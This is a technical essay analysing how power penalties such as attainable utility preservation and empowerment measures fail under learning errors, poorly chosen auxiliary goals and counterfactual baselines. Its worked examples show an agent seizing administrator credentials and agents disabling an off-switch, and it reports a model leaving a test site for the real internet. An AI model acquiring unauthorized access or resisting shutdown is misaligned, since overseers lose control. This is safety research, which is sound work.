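The first factor is the largest possible value. The second, listed in the table below, is the largest error as a share of that value.

| Probability misplaced per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 55% |
| 5% | 31% | 93% |

Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the bound exactly, and it is easy to adapt to the maintenance agent. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent holds an administrator account, and nobody will ever revoke the account. The model wrongly predicts a 0.5% chance at each step that somebody will revoke it for good. The account's true value is 250, but the agent estimates it at 111. The no-op value doesn't contain this error, because an agent that does nothing has no account to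 lose, so the error doesn't cancel in PENALTY.

This bound is a worst case, and a real model's errors will often partly offset each other. But some environments reach the bound, so a better proof can't lower it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model learns.

The AUP gridworlds also hinted at the horizon problem, although the agent there learned its Q-values directly, without a model. In the environment where the agent could push a crate into a corner, Turner and colleagues got the best results at γ ≈ 0.996. Performance fell as γ moved closer to 1, which they attribute to the larger number of samples needed to learn the auxiliary values. Lowering γ made the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for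 moving. Since this trade-off appeared in an environment with a few dozen states, designers of larger systems can't expect to avoid it by choosing γ well.

### Overestimation from taking the maximum

The errors described so far could go in either direction. Q-learning also has a systematic upward bias, because its target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.65. Q-learning uses that number in the targets for earlier states, so the overestimate spreads to them.

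This bias can be helpful for a power penalty. It is largest where many actions are available and the estimates are noisy, as when an agent has just gained administrator access. The agent would then overestimate what the credentials can do, and the penalty for taking them would be too high. However, if the bias is similar everywhere, it mainly inflates SCALE and weakens the penalty.

The usual corrections for overestimated values can cause underestimation instead. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including TD3, which trains two value networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. This suits an agent's own reward, where overoptimism leads to bad choices. Applied to auxiliary values, it would give the lowest estimates, relative to the true values, for the actions on which the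 networks disagree most, which are likely to be unfamiliar ones. A designer who copies a standard algorithm may therefore make new sources of power look less valuable than they are.

### Actions the agent has rarely tried

The penalty for a rarely tried action can change oddly as the agent learns. Suppose the maintenance agent's estimates for taking the credentials all start at zero and move halfway to their true values each time it tries that action in training. It already has the right values for the other two actions, so the ordinary account scores 0.55 throughout.

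| Times the agent has tried the credentials | Scaled penalty | Score for taking them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Many | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before the first attempt, the agent estimates that taking the credentials would destroy all its abilities. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it is as large for this loss as for a large gain. As the estimates rise from zero towards 0.9, the penalty nearly vanishes when they pass the no-op values of around 0.5. After one or two attempts, the agent prefers to take the credentials.

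Continued training corrects this mistake, because an agent that prefers the credentials will take them again and learn what they are worth. If training stops after two attempts, the mistake remains. The actions for which a power penalty matters most are dangerous to practise, so designers have good reason to keep them rare in training.

A neural network has no reliable starting value, such as zero, for actions the agent hasn't tried. It bases its estimates on what it learned about actions that look similar, so it might treat an administrator password like any other password. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It explains that actions outside the data cause large approximation errors, which build up as the agent uses one estimate as the training target for another.

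### Noise inside the absolute value

The absolute value in PENALTY creates another bias. Suppose an action changes nothing, but the estimated difference between it and the no-op has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Without the absolute value, the errors would average out. With it, every error counts as a change, and the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|X| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

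With σ = 0.1 and a typical no-op value of 0.5, a harmless action gets an average scaled penalty of 0.16. Adding auxiliary goals doesn't lower this average, because PENALTY and SCALE both grow in proportion to the number of goals.

Noise adds much less to the penalty for an action that changes the agent's power than to the penalty for a harmless one, so it narrows the gap between the two penalties. If the true difference is large compared with σ, errors in the two directions mostly cancel. For the maintenance agent with σ = 0.3 on each difference and an accurate SCALE, the average scaled penalty rises only from 0.75 to 0.81 for the credentials, but from 0.05 to 0.49 for the ordinary account. The average scores are then 0.19 for the credentials and 0.11 for the ordinary account, so the agent takes the credentials even though it overestimates both penalties.

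Noise doesn't affect the no-op's penalty, which is always zero because the formula subtracts the no-op's value from itself. With enough noise, the agent will therefore do nothing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job. This is reasonable if the penalty is accurate, but if noise is keeping the agent idle, lowering λ also weakens the penalty on real gains in power.

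### Why empowerment estimates tend to be low

A designer might penalize empowerment instead of using auxiliary goals. This requires estimating the mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later observes, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Exact methods must enumerate the possibilities, so they work only for small problems.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a learned approximation. They start by writing the mutual information between a sequence of actions *a* and the resulting state *s′* as a reduction in uncertainty:

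$$I(a;s') = H(a) - H(a \mid s')$$

H(a) is the uncertainty about which actions the agent took, and H(a | s′) is what remains of it after one has seen the result. Computing the second term requires the true probability of each action sequence given the result, which nobody has. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network, the decoder *q*, to guess the actions from the result:

$$I(a;s') \ge H(a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(a \mid s')\right]$$

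The estimate equals the agent's true empowerment only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose an agent can bring about four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits regardless of the decoder. A perfect decoder gives an estimate of 2 bits. One that assigns 70% to the right action and 10% to each of the others gives about 1.5, and one that assigns 25% to each action gives 0.

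Empowerment is also a maximum over the ways an agent could act, which an estimator has to find. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this maximum potential empowerment in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, and distinguish it from effective empowerment, which is what a particular set of skills achieves. If training finds only an approximately optimal set of skills, the result is again a lower bound. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that the effective empowerment of an agent's current policy can be a very weak bound on the maximum. Skillset Empowerment, which *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) describes as a leading algorithm, gives a tighter lower bound than earlier methods.

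An empowerment estimator can miss the state where empowerment is highest. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared several estimators on problems with known answers. For a ball in a box, all of them correctly found that empowerment was highest in the middle. For a pendulum, empowerment is highest when the pendulum balances upright, and only two of the five methods closely matched the known pattern. When the input was images, Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to assign the upright position a high value. The paper's own method fits a simplified model of how actions affect outcomes and calculates its capacity directly instead of using a variational lower bound, so its accuracy depends on how well the model fits.

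Most of this research aims to build agents that seek empowerment, usually to help them explore. A lower bound suits that purpose, because an agent that raises the bound must have at least that much control. A penalty needs an upper bound, because an agent with a low lower bound could still have a lot of power. The decoder may have failed to recognize what the agent can do.

Suppose the agent starts with four possible outcomes, or 2 bits, and the decoder can distinguish all of them. New credentials raise the number of outcomes to 64, or 6 bits, but the decoder can still distinguish only four groups of them. The estimate is 2 bits before and after, so the agent receives no penalty for a real gain of 4 bits. To be sure of not underestimating a gain, designers would need an upper bound on the agent's power after the action and a lower bound on its power at the baseline.

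### A limit on certifying mutual information

More data would help a poor decoder, but there is a limit to what data can guarantee. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number which, with 99% confidence, is no higher than the true mutual information. If the method makes no assumptions about where the data came from, its answer will almost never exceed

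$$2\ln N + 5$$

The estimate is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is limited for a reason similar to the birthday problem. If there are a few hundred times N² equally likely outcomes, N samples will probably contain no repeats, and the same is true if there are vastly more outcomes. The samples can't distinguish these cases, so a method that has to be right in both can't return a higher value than is correct for the case with fewer outcomes.

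With a million samples, an estimator can certify at most about 47 bits of empowerment. An agent that can set 100 switches independently has an empowerment of 100 bits, and certifying that would take about 90 trillion samples. If the agent went from controlling 60 switches to controlling 100, the certified figure could be 47 bits both times, and a penalty on the difference would then be zero. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) cites this limit as a reason why sampling-based methods have been confined to low-dimensional problems.

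The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, so an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it works well in their experiments when mutual information is large. A designer who knows something about the environment, such as the number of switches, can also do better than the theorem's limit.

### Empowerment of language model agents

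Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested a decision similar to the maintenance agent's. They modified a simulated shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. The researchers then estimated how much each action influenced what the agent later observed. The estimates averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones.

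This is encouraging because the estimator detected a gain in access without anybody labelling it as one. But the true quantity can't be negative, so the negative average for invalid attempts is wrong by at least a third of the average for valid ones. Song and colleagues' estimator subtracts one lower bound from another, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimator also learned from many successful logins. GPT-4o without memory never logged in, so an estimator trained only on that agent's records would have had no examples of what a valid password does.

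Errors also occurred in the other direction. In a simulated customer-service task for a retailer, small models invented many different invalid commands and got back many different error messages. The estimator counted this variety as influence, so the weakest models appeared to have the most influence. In another test, the estimate for a Qwen model was surprisingly high because the model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. Song and colleagues treat that estimate as inflated because leaving didn't help with the task, but for a power penalty the high estimate would be a useful warning.

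### Underestimated costs in safe reinforcement learning

The closest evidence on how learning error affects a penalty in practice comes from safe reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward while keeping some cost, such as collisions, below a limit. Many methods multiply the estimated future cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises when the estimate exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.

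Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost leads an agent to underestimate costs, just as choosing the highest estimated value leads it to overestimate values. If ten actions each have a true cost of 0.5 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate averages about 0.35. The agent moves towards actions whose costs it underestimates, then uses those estimates as training targets for other estimates. Wu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for off-policy methods, which learn from data that other policies collected, because these methods estimate costs less accurately.

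They tested this with SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy method, by comparing its cost estimates with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. SAC-Lag severely underestimated its costs and often exceeded the cost limit. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison for two other methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, estimating each true value from 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated costs during training in a range of environments. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same problem for agents that learn only from recorded data. Several of these papers, and *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), deliberately raise the cost estimates to compensate.

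Wu and colleagues also explain why costs need more accurate estimates than rewards. An agent can choose well with badly wrong reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly, but a cost has to be compared with a fixed limit, so a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of that limit. A power penalty has a similar weakness. The maintenance agent's first set of estimates correctly ranked taking the credentials as the largest change in power, but the agent still took them because the estimated change was too small to outweigh the extra reward.

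These experiments measured ordinary safety costs, so they support the concern about power penalties only by analogy. Unlike those costs, the auxiliary values in a power penalty come from maximization, which biases each of them upwards. The downward bias arises later, when the agent chooses actions partly for their low estimated penalties. Which bias is larger probably depends on the environment and on how often the agent has tried the actions that would give it power.

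## Goals built from learned features or from the agent's own reward

More training would correct many of the errors in an agent's auxiliary values, but it wouldn't help if the values were accurate and belonged to the wrong goals. Suppose the designers replace the maintenance agent's four auxiliary goals with one that rewards it for keeping the server room cool. The agent can attain 0.50 on this goal if it does nothing or uses the ordinary account, and 0.52 if it takes the administrator credentials, since it could then switch off a few more machines. The scaled penalty for the credentials is 0.04, so they score 0.96 against 0.60 for the ordinary account, and the agent takes them even though its value estimates are accurate. The penalty would change the agent's choice only if the credentials raised what it could attain on the cooling goal above 0.70.

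### Choosing what to measure

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that AUP still needs somebody to specify which tasks the agent might do in future. In its example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system will favor the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of something harmless.

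Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a more extreme case in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and a billion years later the orbits of the planets have shifted. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to derive from what people value.

Turner had hoped to avoid this, and cited value-neutrality as a large part of AUP's appeal. Designers wouldn't have to tell the agent what people care about, because a large gain in power helps with almost any goal. That is plausible for a gain like taking over a data center, but much less plausible for a moderate gain measured with a narrow goal like keeping the server room cool.

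The same choice arises with empowerment. Ji and colleagues trained a simulated ant to seek empowerment in an arena with a ball. When they measured its control over all 42 quantities in the simulation, including its joint angles and its own position, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When they measured only its control over the ball's position, it walked to the ball. With the sign reversed, the first measure would penalize the ant for going to the middle, and the second would penalize the same ant in the same arena for approaching the ball.

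### The SafeLife encoder

In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal came from an encoder trained on frames from random exploration. The game is a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent might earn reward for creating gray cells in marked areas, for example, and the reward does not change if the agent destroys patterns of green cells on the way. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted.

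Turner and colleagues usually collected 100,000 training frames, 12,500 from each of eight levels, then shrank them and converted them to grayscale. They used these frames to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compressed each frame into a single number, and the decoder tried to reconstruct the frame from that number. The encoder's output served as the auxiliary reward, so the auxiliary goal was to reach frames with high outputs. The agent spent 1 million steps learning Q_E, the Q-function for this goal, and the remaining 3.9 million steps learning its task under a penalty based on the fixed Q_E.

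In this experiment, "power" means the ability to reach frames that the encoder gives a high number. Nobody chose what that number should represent. It might rise with the count of living cells in view or with the amount of wall.

To test whether the encoder mattered, the researchers also tried a random projection, which replaces the encoder's output with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken frame. In the append-still-easy task, where the agent creates gray cells in an otherwise static level, the encoder version had 27.8% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. The random projection reduced side effects only slightly. In prune-still-easy, where the agent removes red cells, the encoder version avoided about a quarter of the side effects, while the random projection avoided almost none.

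The two were closer in append-spawn, where some cells randomly create new ones. The encoder version had 39% of the unpenalized agent's side effects and the projection had 52%. (The paper also describes the projection as doing "extremely poorly" on this task, which doesn't fit that figure, but its discussion section says the projection worked well there.)

The learned encoder and the random projection were tested with different penalty weights, so comparing their results doesn't show whether a learned code measures ability better than an arbitrary one. According to the paper's list of settings, λ was 0.001 for the random projection but rose from 0.001 to 0.1 for the encoder. Because the SafeLife formula has no SCALE, the strength of the penalty also depends on the size of the auxiliary values, which can differ between the two rewards. Some of the projection's poor results may therefore come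 from a penalty that was too weak.

A single number is a very crude summary of a frame, but longer codes usually led to more side effects when Turner and colleagues tried codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers in append-still-easy. The reward was a random weighted sum of the numbers. Longer codes also made the reward harder to learn, and the researchers suspect that the resulting Q-functions were poor. However, a code of 16 numbers showed promise when every episode took place in a new level. The researchers speculate that one number can't encode so many different levels properly. Designers thus have to balance how much the code omits against how well the agent can learn the goal's values.

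Adding auxiliary goals didn't help either. One goal worked well, but four or eight did worse, which surprised the researchers because adding goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. Still, for each number of training levels, even the worst version of AUP they tried had fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty. They suggest that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many goals, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage.

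This is good evidence that a nearly arbitrary goal can detect damage. It is much weaker evidence that such a goal can detect gains in power, because the score counted only changes to green cells. Nothing in SafeLife corresponds to the administrator credentials, and even if a goal's value falls when the agent damages its surroundings, it may not rise when the agent gains new access.

### What an encoder can omit

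An autoencoder is trained to reproduce frames, so losing a detail that takes up little of the picture adds little to its training error. The agent in SafeLife sees 25 by 25 cells, so one changed cell is 0.16% of its view. In a company's computer system, the difference between a read-only account and an administrator account may be one word in a configuration file.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter raised this problem with the example of killing one person in a world of many. The death changes the world as a whole very little, so the Q-values for the encoder's goal may hardly change. Turner expected smaller changes in attainable utility to be harder to detect, but didn't understand the autoencoder well enough to predict more than that. Turner thought distance would be a bigger problem, because a robot's large effect on something a mile away may not appear in any of the auxiliary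 values. Another participant suggested comparing the codes after a run of no-ops, so that the consequences of small actions have time to appear. That might catch delayed effects, but only those the agent eventually observes.

Damage is easier to observe in SafeLife because the game's physics is entirely local, as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) explains. The agent acts on cells next to it, so any damage begins inside its field of view, even if it later spreads. Damage outside the view can affect the auxiliary value only through frames the agent might reach later, and at the experiments' discount factor of 0.97, a frame 50 steps away has only 22% of its full weight. By contrast, the maintenance agent could delete a backup in another country with one command, and its own screen might look the same afterwards.

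The encoder also depends on what the agent saw while acting at random. An agent that types random characters will almost never log in as an administrator, so the training frames would contain no administrator screens. The encoder would still give such a screen a code, but nothing in its training determines whether that code is high or low. In SafeLife, the agent explored further while learning Q_E because it was then pursuing high codes, but the encoder had already finished training.

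Features can be too detailed. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, an agent that predicts fine details will find that every action changes many things, such as the weather. The penalty would then be large for everything except doing nothing. They also warn that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own features, and designers would then lose control over how detailed those features are. Naiff and Goel add that a measure of impact should still match people's idea of impact after the agent revises its world model. They found little research on how to ensure this.

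### Learning features from control

An alternative to redrawing frames is to learn features from what the agent can control. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026), an agent learns many skills while a network is trained to identify which skill it used from its starting state and a later one. The network needs only features that distinguish skills, so it can leave out whatever the agent's behaviour doesn't affect. In three test environments with added noise, the learned representation was at least about a thousand times more sensitive to the real state than to the noise. This insensitivity to noise would help with Lindner and colleagues' weather problem.

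The method learns a forward representation, which groups states by what the agent can do next, and a backward representation, which groups them by how the agent could have reached them. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is locked half the time. The same actions lead to the locked door and the open door, so the backward representation groups the two states together, even though the agent has many more options when the door is open. A power penalty that used only the backward representation would therefore be the same in both states.

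Using only the forward representation causes the opposite problem. In a small example, Bastankhah and colleagues forced the network to treat two outcomes as the same because they led to similar futures. Measured empowerment at the starting state fell from 0.69 nats (one bit, the value of a choice between two outcomes) to 0, although the agent could still make that choice.

Bastankhah and colleagues also prove that in some environments even the two representations together miss features that matter for control. They point out that representations trained on a reward can discard features that are irrelevant to the current task but essential for others. This is a problem for auxiliary goals built from features an agent learned on the job. The maintenance agent may not have needed to represent the payroll system, for example, so its features might not show that it has gained access to it.

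Learning features from control is a safety drawback because the agent has to practise controlling things. Garg and colleagues avoid this by estimating empowerment from recorded data. True empowerment values are intractable in these environments, so they checked whether maps of their estimates looked sensible. Their map of a maze did, with high values at junctions and low values in dead ends. They also adapted four existing estimators to recorded data. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another was virtually unbounded, and none produced a comparable map, so suitable data alone is not enough.

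Even the sensible estimates can conflict with ordinary ideas of power. When a robot arm picked up a block and carried it, estimated empowerment fell because the gripper had to stay closed to hold it. The estimate rose again as the arm put the block down. A penalty on gains in this measure would therefore penalize the robot for releasing the block but not for lifting it.

The auxiliary values can also be the values of situations the agent imagines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares these values after an action with those after doing nothing, and averages the decreases. Like relative reachability, this penalty may discourage damage but not gains in power.

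### Using the agent's own reward

Designers could avoid learned features by using the agent's task reward as the auxiliary goal. Turner proposed this for very capable agents, arguing that they usually gain power to achieve their own goals. If the penalty measures some other goal, such as staying switched on, a clever agent may find a way to become much better at its own task without becoming measurably better at surviving. For instance, it might build a device that keeps its survival value constant. If the penalty instead measures the agent's ability to earn its own reward, the agent can't increase that ability without changing the measurement.

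Keeping the best attainable value under R from rising also limits the best attainable value under R_AUP, the penalized reward that the agent maximizes. Turner argues that this holds because the penalty only subtracts from R, so the best attainable value under R_AUP can never exceed the best attainable value under R.

Turner made three further changes to the formula. It ignores the reward for the current step, so that the agent doesn't pay merely for doing its job. It counts only increases, because an agent that acts modestly will often give up some of its potential reward. And it replaces SCALE with the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, so that the penalty doesn't fade as the agent becomes more powerful:

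$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here V and Q are the optimal values for the task reward, and *s_a* and *s_∅* are the next states after the action and after the no-op. In the gridworld with an off-switch, this agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. An agent with a separate auxiliary goal disabled it for any λ up to 1.

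The proposal suits an agent that aims to maximize its task reward. Turner has since added a warning to the essay that treating a reward function as the agent's goal is a misconception, because rewards shape an agent during training but don't necessarily become its goal. If the maintenance agent pursues something other than its assigned reward, it can gain power for that purpose while its ability to earn the assigned reward stays the same. The penalty also no longer protects anything unrelated to the task, because the formula includes no other goals and ignores losses.

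### Shah's derivation

Shah replied that, under certain assumptions, the own-reward penalty doesn't measure power at all. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. If the agent takes the optimal action, and doing nothing would be worse, the numerator and denominator of Turner's fraction differ only by a factor of γ:

$$V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing) = \gamma\,\big(V(s_a) - V(s_\varnothing)\big)$$

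The penalty for every optimal action is then λ/γ, regardless of how much the action improves the agent's position. Restarting a crashed printer and taking over a data center would receive the same penalty if each were the best action at the time. Shah also concluded that the agent could never switch permanently to its optimal policy, because the total penalty would be infinite. That conclusion depends on summing the penalties without discounting. With the usual discounting, the total is finite and an agent can follow its optimal policy if the reward is large enough, but the penalty is still the same for every optimal action.

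Shah then asked what would happen with a constant in place of the denominator. This derivation adds the assumptions that the no-op leaves the state exactly as it was and that the agent never takes an action worse than the no-op. The value after a no-op is then just the value of the current state, so the penalty at step *i* is λ(V(s_{i+1}) − V(s_i)). Most of these terms partly cancel when one adds them up along the agent's path:

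$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\lambda\big(V(s_{i+1})-V(s_i)\big) = -\lambda V(s_0) + \frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i V(s_i)$$

The agent can't change the value of its starting state, so the first term on the right doesn't affect its choices. The rest penalizes the agent for every state it visits, in proportion to how good that state is for its task.

Suppose the maintenance agent gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the company's systems are running, and γ is 0.9. In one future, it has repaired everything and handed back its access, and the systems will keep running without it. In another, it holds the administrator credentials and uses them to keep the systems running. Both states have a value of 10, so the penalty is about 1.1λ per step whether the agent has finished the job or held on to power.

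Shah thought this resembled satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, or quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better actions. Such an agent might well be safer than one that tries to maximize reward. But its designers would limit how well it does its task, and would learn little about its power from the size of the penalty.

The sum wouldn't simplify this way in a company's network, where things change while the agent does nothing and many outcomes are random. The example of the two futures would still hold, because any measure based only on the value of the agent's own task will give both futures the same number. To distinguish them, the designers would need at least one other goal that the credentials help with and the finished repairs don't, so they would be choosing auxiliary goals again.

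## Predicting what would have happened without the action

Even with well-chosen auxiliary goals, the agent must predict what would have happened if it had done nothing, because AUP measures gains in power against that baseline. The maintenance agent's penalty for taking the credentials was large because the agent correctly expected not to have them if it did nothing. Such predictions are unusually hard to get right because an agent that acts never finds out what doing nothing would have led to.

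### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the agent's present situation with the one it started in. The agent only has to remember that situation and estimate what it could have attained from there. But the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. With this baseline, penalties on reachability or attainable utility led it to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the meal would be irreversible.

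The inaction baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had never acted. Comparing against this baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer's meal, but the agent has to predict an alternative history that grows longer with every step. After a month of work, the maintenance agent would have to predict what state the network would be in without that month of maintenance.

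This baseline can also lead the agent to undo its own work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction forecast, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase is intact. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

AUP normally uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which branches off from the previous state. The agent only has to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing instead of its latest action. It is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, so returning the vase to the belt doesn't reduce its penalty.

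### Simulating further inaction

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase will break two steps later. Just after the action, the agent could still rescue the vase, so the attainable values have hardly changed. Once the vase has broken, it is broken in the baseline too, so later comparisons also miss the damage.

The usual remedy is a rollout, which continues the simulation beyond the first step. The agent simulates the action followed by *n* no-ops. It then simulates *n* + 1 no-ops from the same starting point, and compares what it could attain at the end of each branch:

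$$\text{PENALTY}_n(s,a) = \sum_i \left|V_i(s_{a,\varnothing,\ldots,\varnothing}) - V_i(s_{\varnothing,\varnothing,\ldots,\varnothing})\right|$$

Turner and colleagues make this comparison at a single later step, so they miss any damage that comes after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead give each branch a weighted average over the whole rollout:

$$RV_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_i(s^{(k)})$$

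Here *s*^(k) is the state after *k* no-ops. If an intact vase is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a vase that will break in two steps has a rollout value of 0.19. A vase that stays safe has a rollout value of 1, so putting it on the belt lowers the rollout value by 0.81.

Chance can make the two branches differ even when the action has no effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a colleague will grant the agent access, whatever the agent does. If the agent simulates each branch once, the branches will differ half the time, and a harmless action will appear to cause a large change in power. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of a single trajectory from each branch.

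### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues tested rollouts in a gridworld where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but it can get there only by disabling the switch. The right behavior is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

A simplified version with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, shows why a one-step comparison fails. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step has a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing at that step has a Q-value of 249, because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the second step instead. Dividing the difference of 1 by the no-op value gives a scaled penalty of 0.004. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given a difference of 250.

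The table shows how the versions of AUP did on this test and two others. In one, the agent might put a rescued vase back on a belt, and in the other, it might block a pallet it should leave alone.

| Version of AUP | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise baseline, model-free | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Fail | Pass | Fail |
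| Inaction baseline | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model-free version had no simulator and compared single steps. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those settings the agent never finishes its task. The planning version passed at the default λ of 0.67. In its simulations, the agent kept running if it disabled the switch and then waited, but was shut down if it only waited.

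That planning agent learned only its auxiliary values. Its simulator was perfect and predicted with certainty that waiting would end in shutdown. The model-free agent failed because of the one-step comparison, and the simplified example shows that it would have failed even with exact values. The experiment shows that the formula works when the forecast is right, but no agent in it had to learn to predict what follows a series of no-ops. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model to compute no-op outcomes, and they left computing the baseline without one to future work.

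Shutdown in the gridworld also followed a fixed rule. In a company, it would depend on whether a person decides to press the button, and that decision is much harder to simulate.

Results for the starting-state baseline also vary with the implementation. Krakovna and colleagues used the same off-switch environment, and their agent left the switch alone under every penalty they combined with that baseline.

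### What to simulate after the action

Following the action with no-ops can exaggerate its effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers jumping but can't plan its landing, because it can't act again in the simulation after the jump. The maintenance agent would have the same problem with a routine database upgrade. It has to stop the database and restart it a minute later, but in the rollout it never restarts the database, so the upgrade appears much more harmful than it is.

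Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-ops with other rollout policies, such as the agent's current one. This would let the agent restart the database in simulation but would bring back the off-switch problem. If both branches continue with the agent's own policy, the no-op branch becomes "wait one step, then disable the switch", so the agent stays on in both branches and the penalty nearly vanishes. If only the action branch uses the agent's policy, doing nothing now also incurs a penalty, because the penalty counts what the agent would do next.

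Simulating the agent's own policy also requires a complete model of the environment, as Vika (2020) points out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Inaction rollouts need only a partial model that predicts what follows a no-op in each state.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe default either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car will crash if the agent does nothing, so compared with that baseline, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. AUP's absolute value would also penalize it for steering, since an intact car can do more than a wrecked one. They suggest following the road as the baseline, but such a policy is hard to define for tasks in general. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. The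 agent would then have to predict the results of that policy, and designers would have to make sure that the policy itself didn't gain power.

### A false forecast in the maintenance example

Suppose the maintenance agent's model wrongly predicts that a colleague is about to hand over the administrator credentials, whatever the agent does. It then forecasts the same values after a no-op as after taking the credentials: 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. PENALTY for taking them is zero, so taking them scores 1.0. The ordinary job still changes the value for the second goal by 0.1, but SCALE has risen from 2.0 to 3.5, so the job scores 0.57. The agent therefore takes the credentials, even though it correctly estimates what they would let it do.

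If the agent believes the hand-over has probability *p*, PENALTY for taking the credentials is 1.5(1 − *p*) and SCALE is 2 + 1.5*p*.

| Believed chance of a hand-over | Score for taking credentials | Score for ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The two scores are equal at about 29%. Below that, the agent makes the right choice in spite of its mistake.

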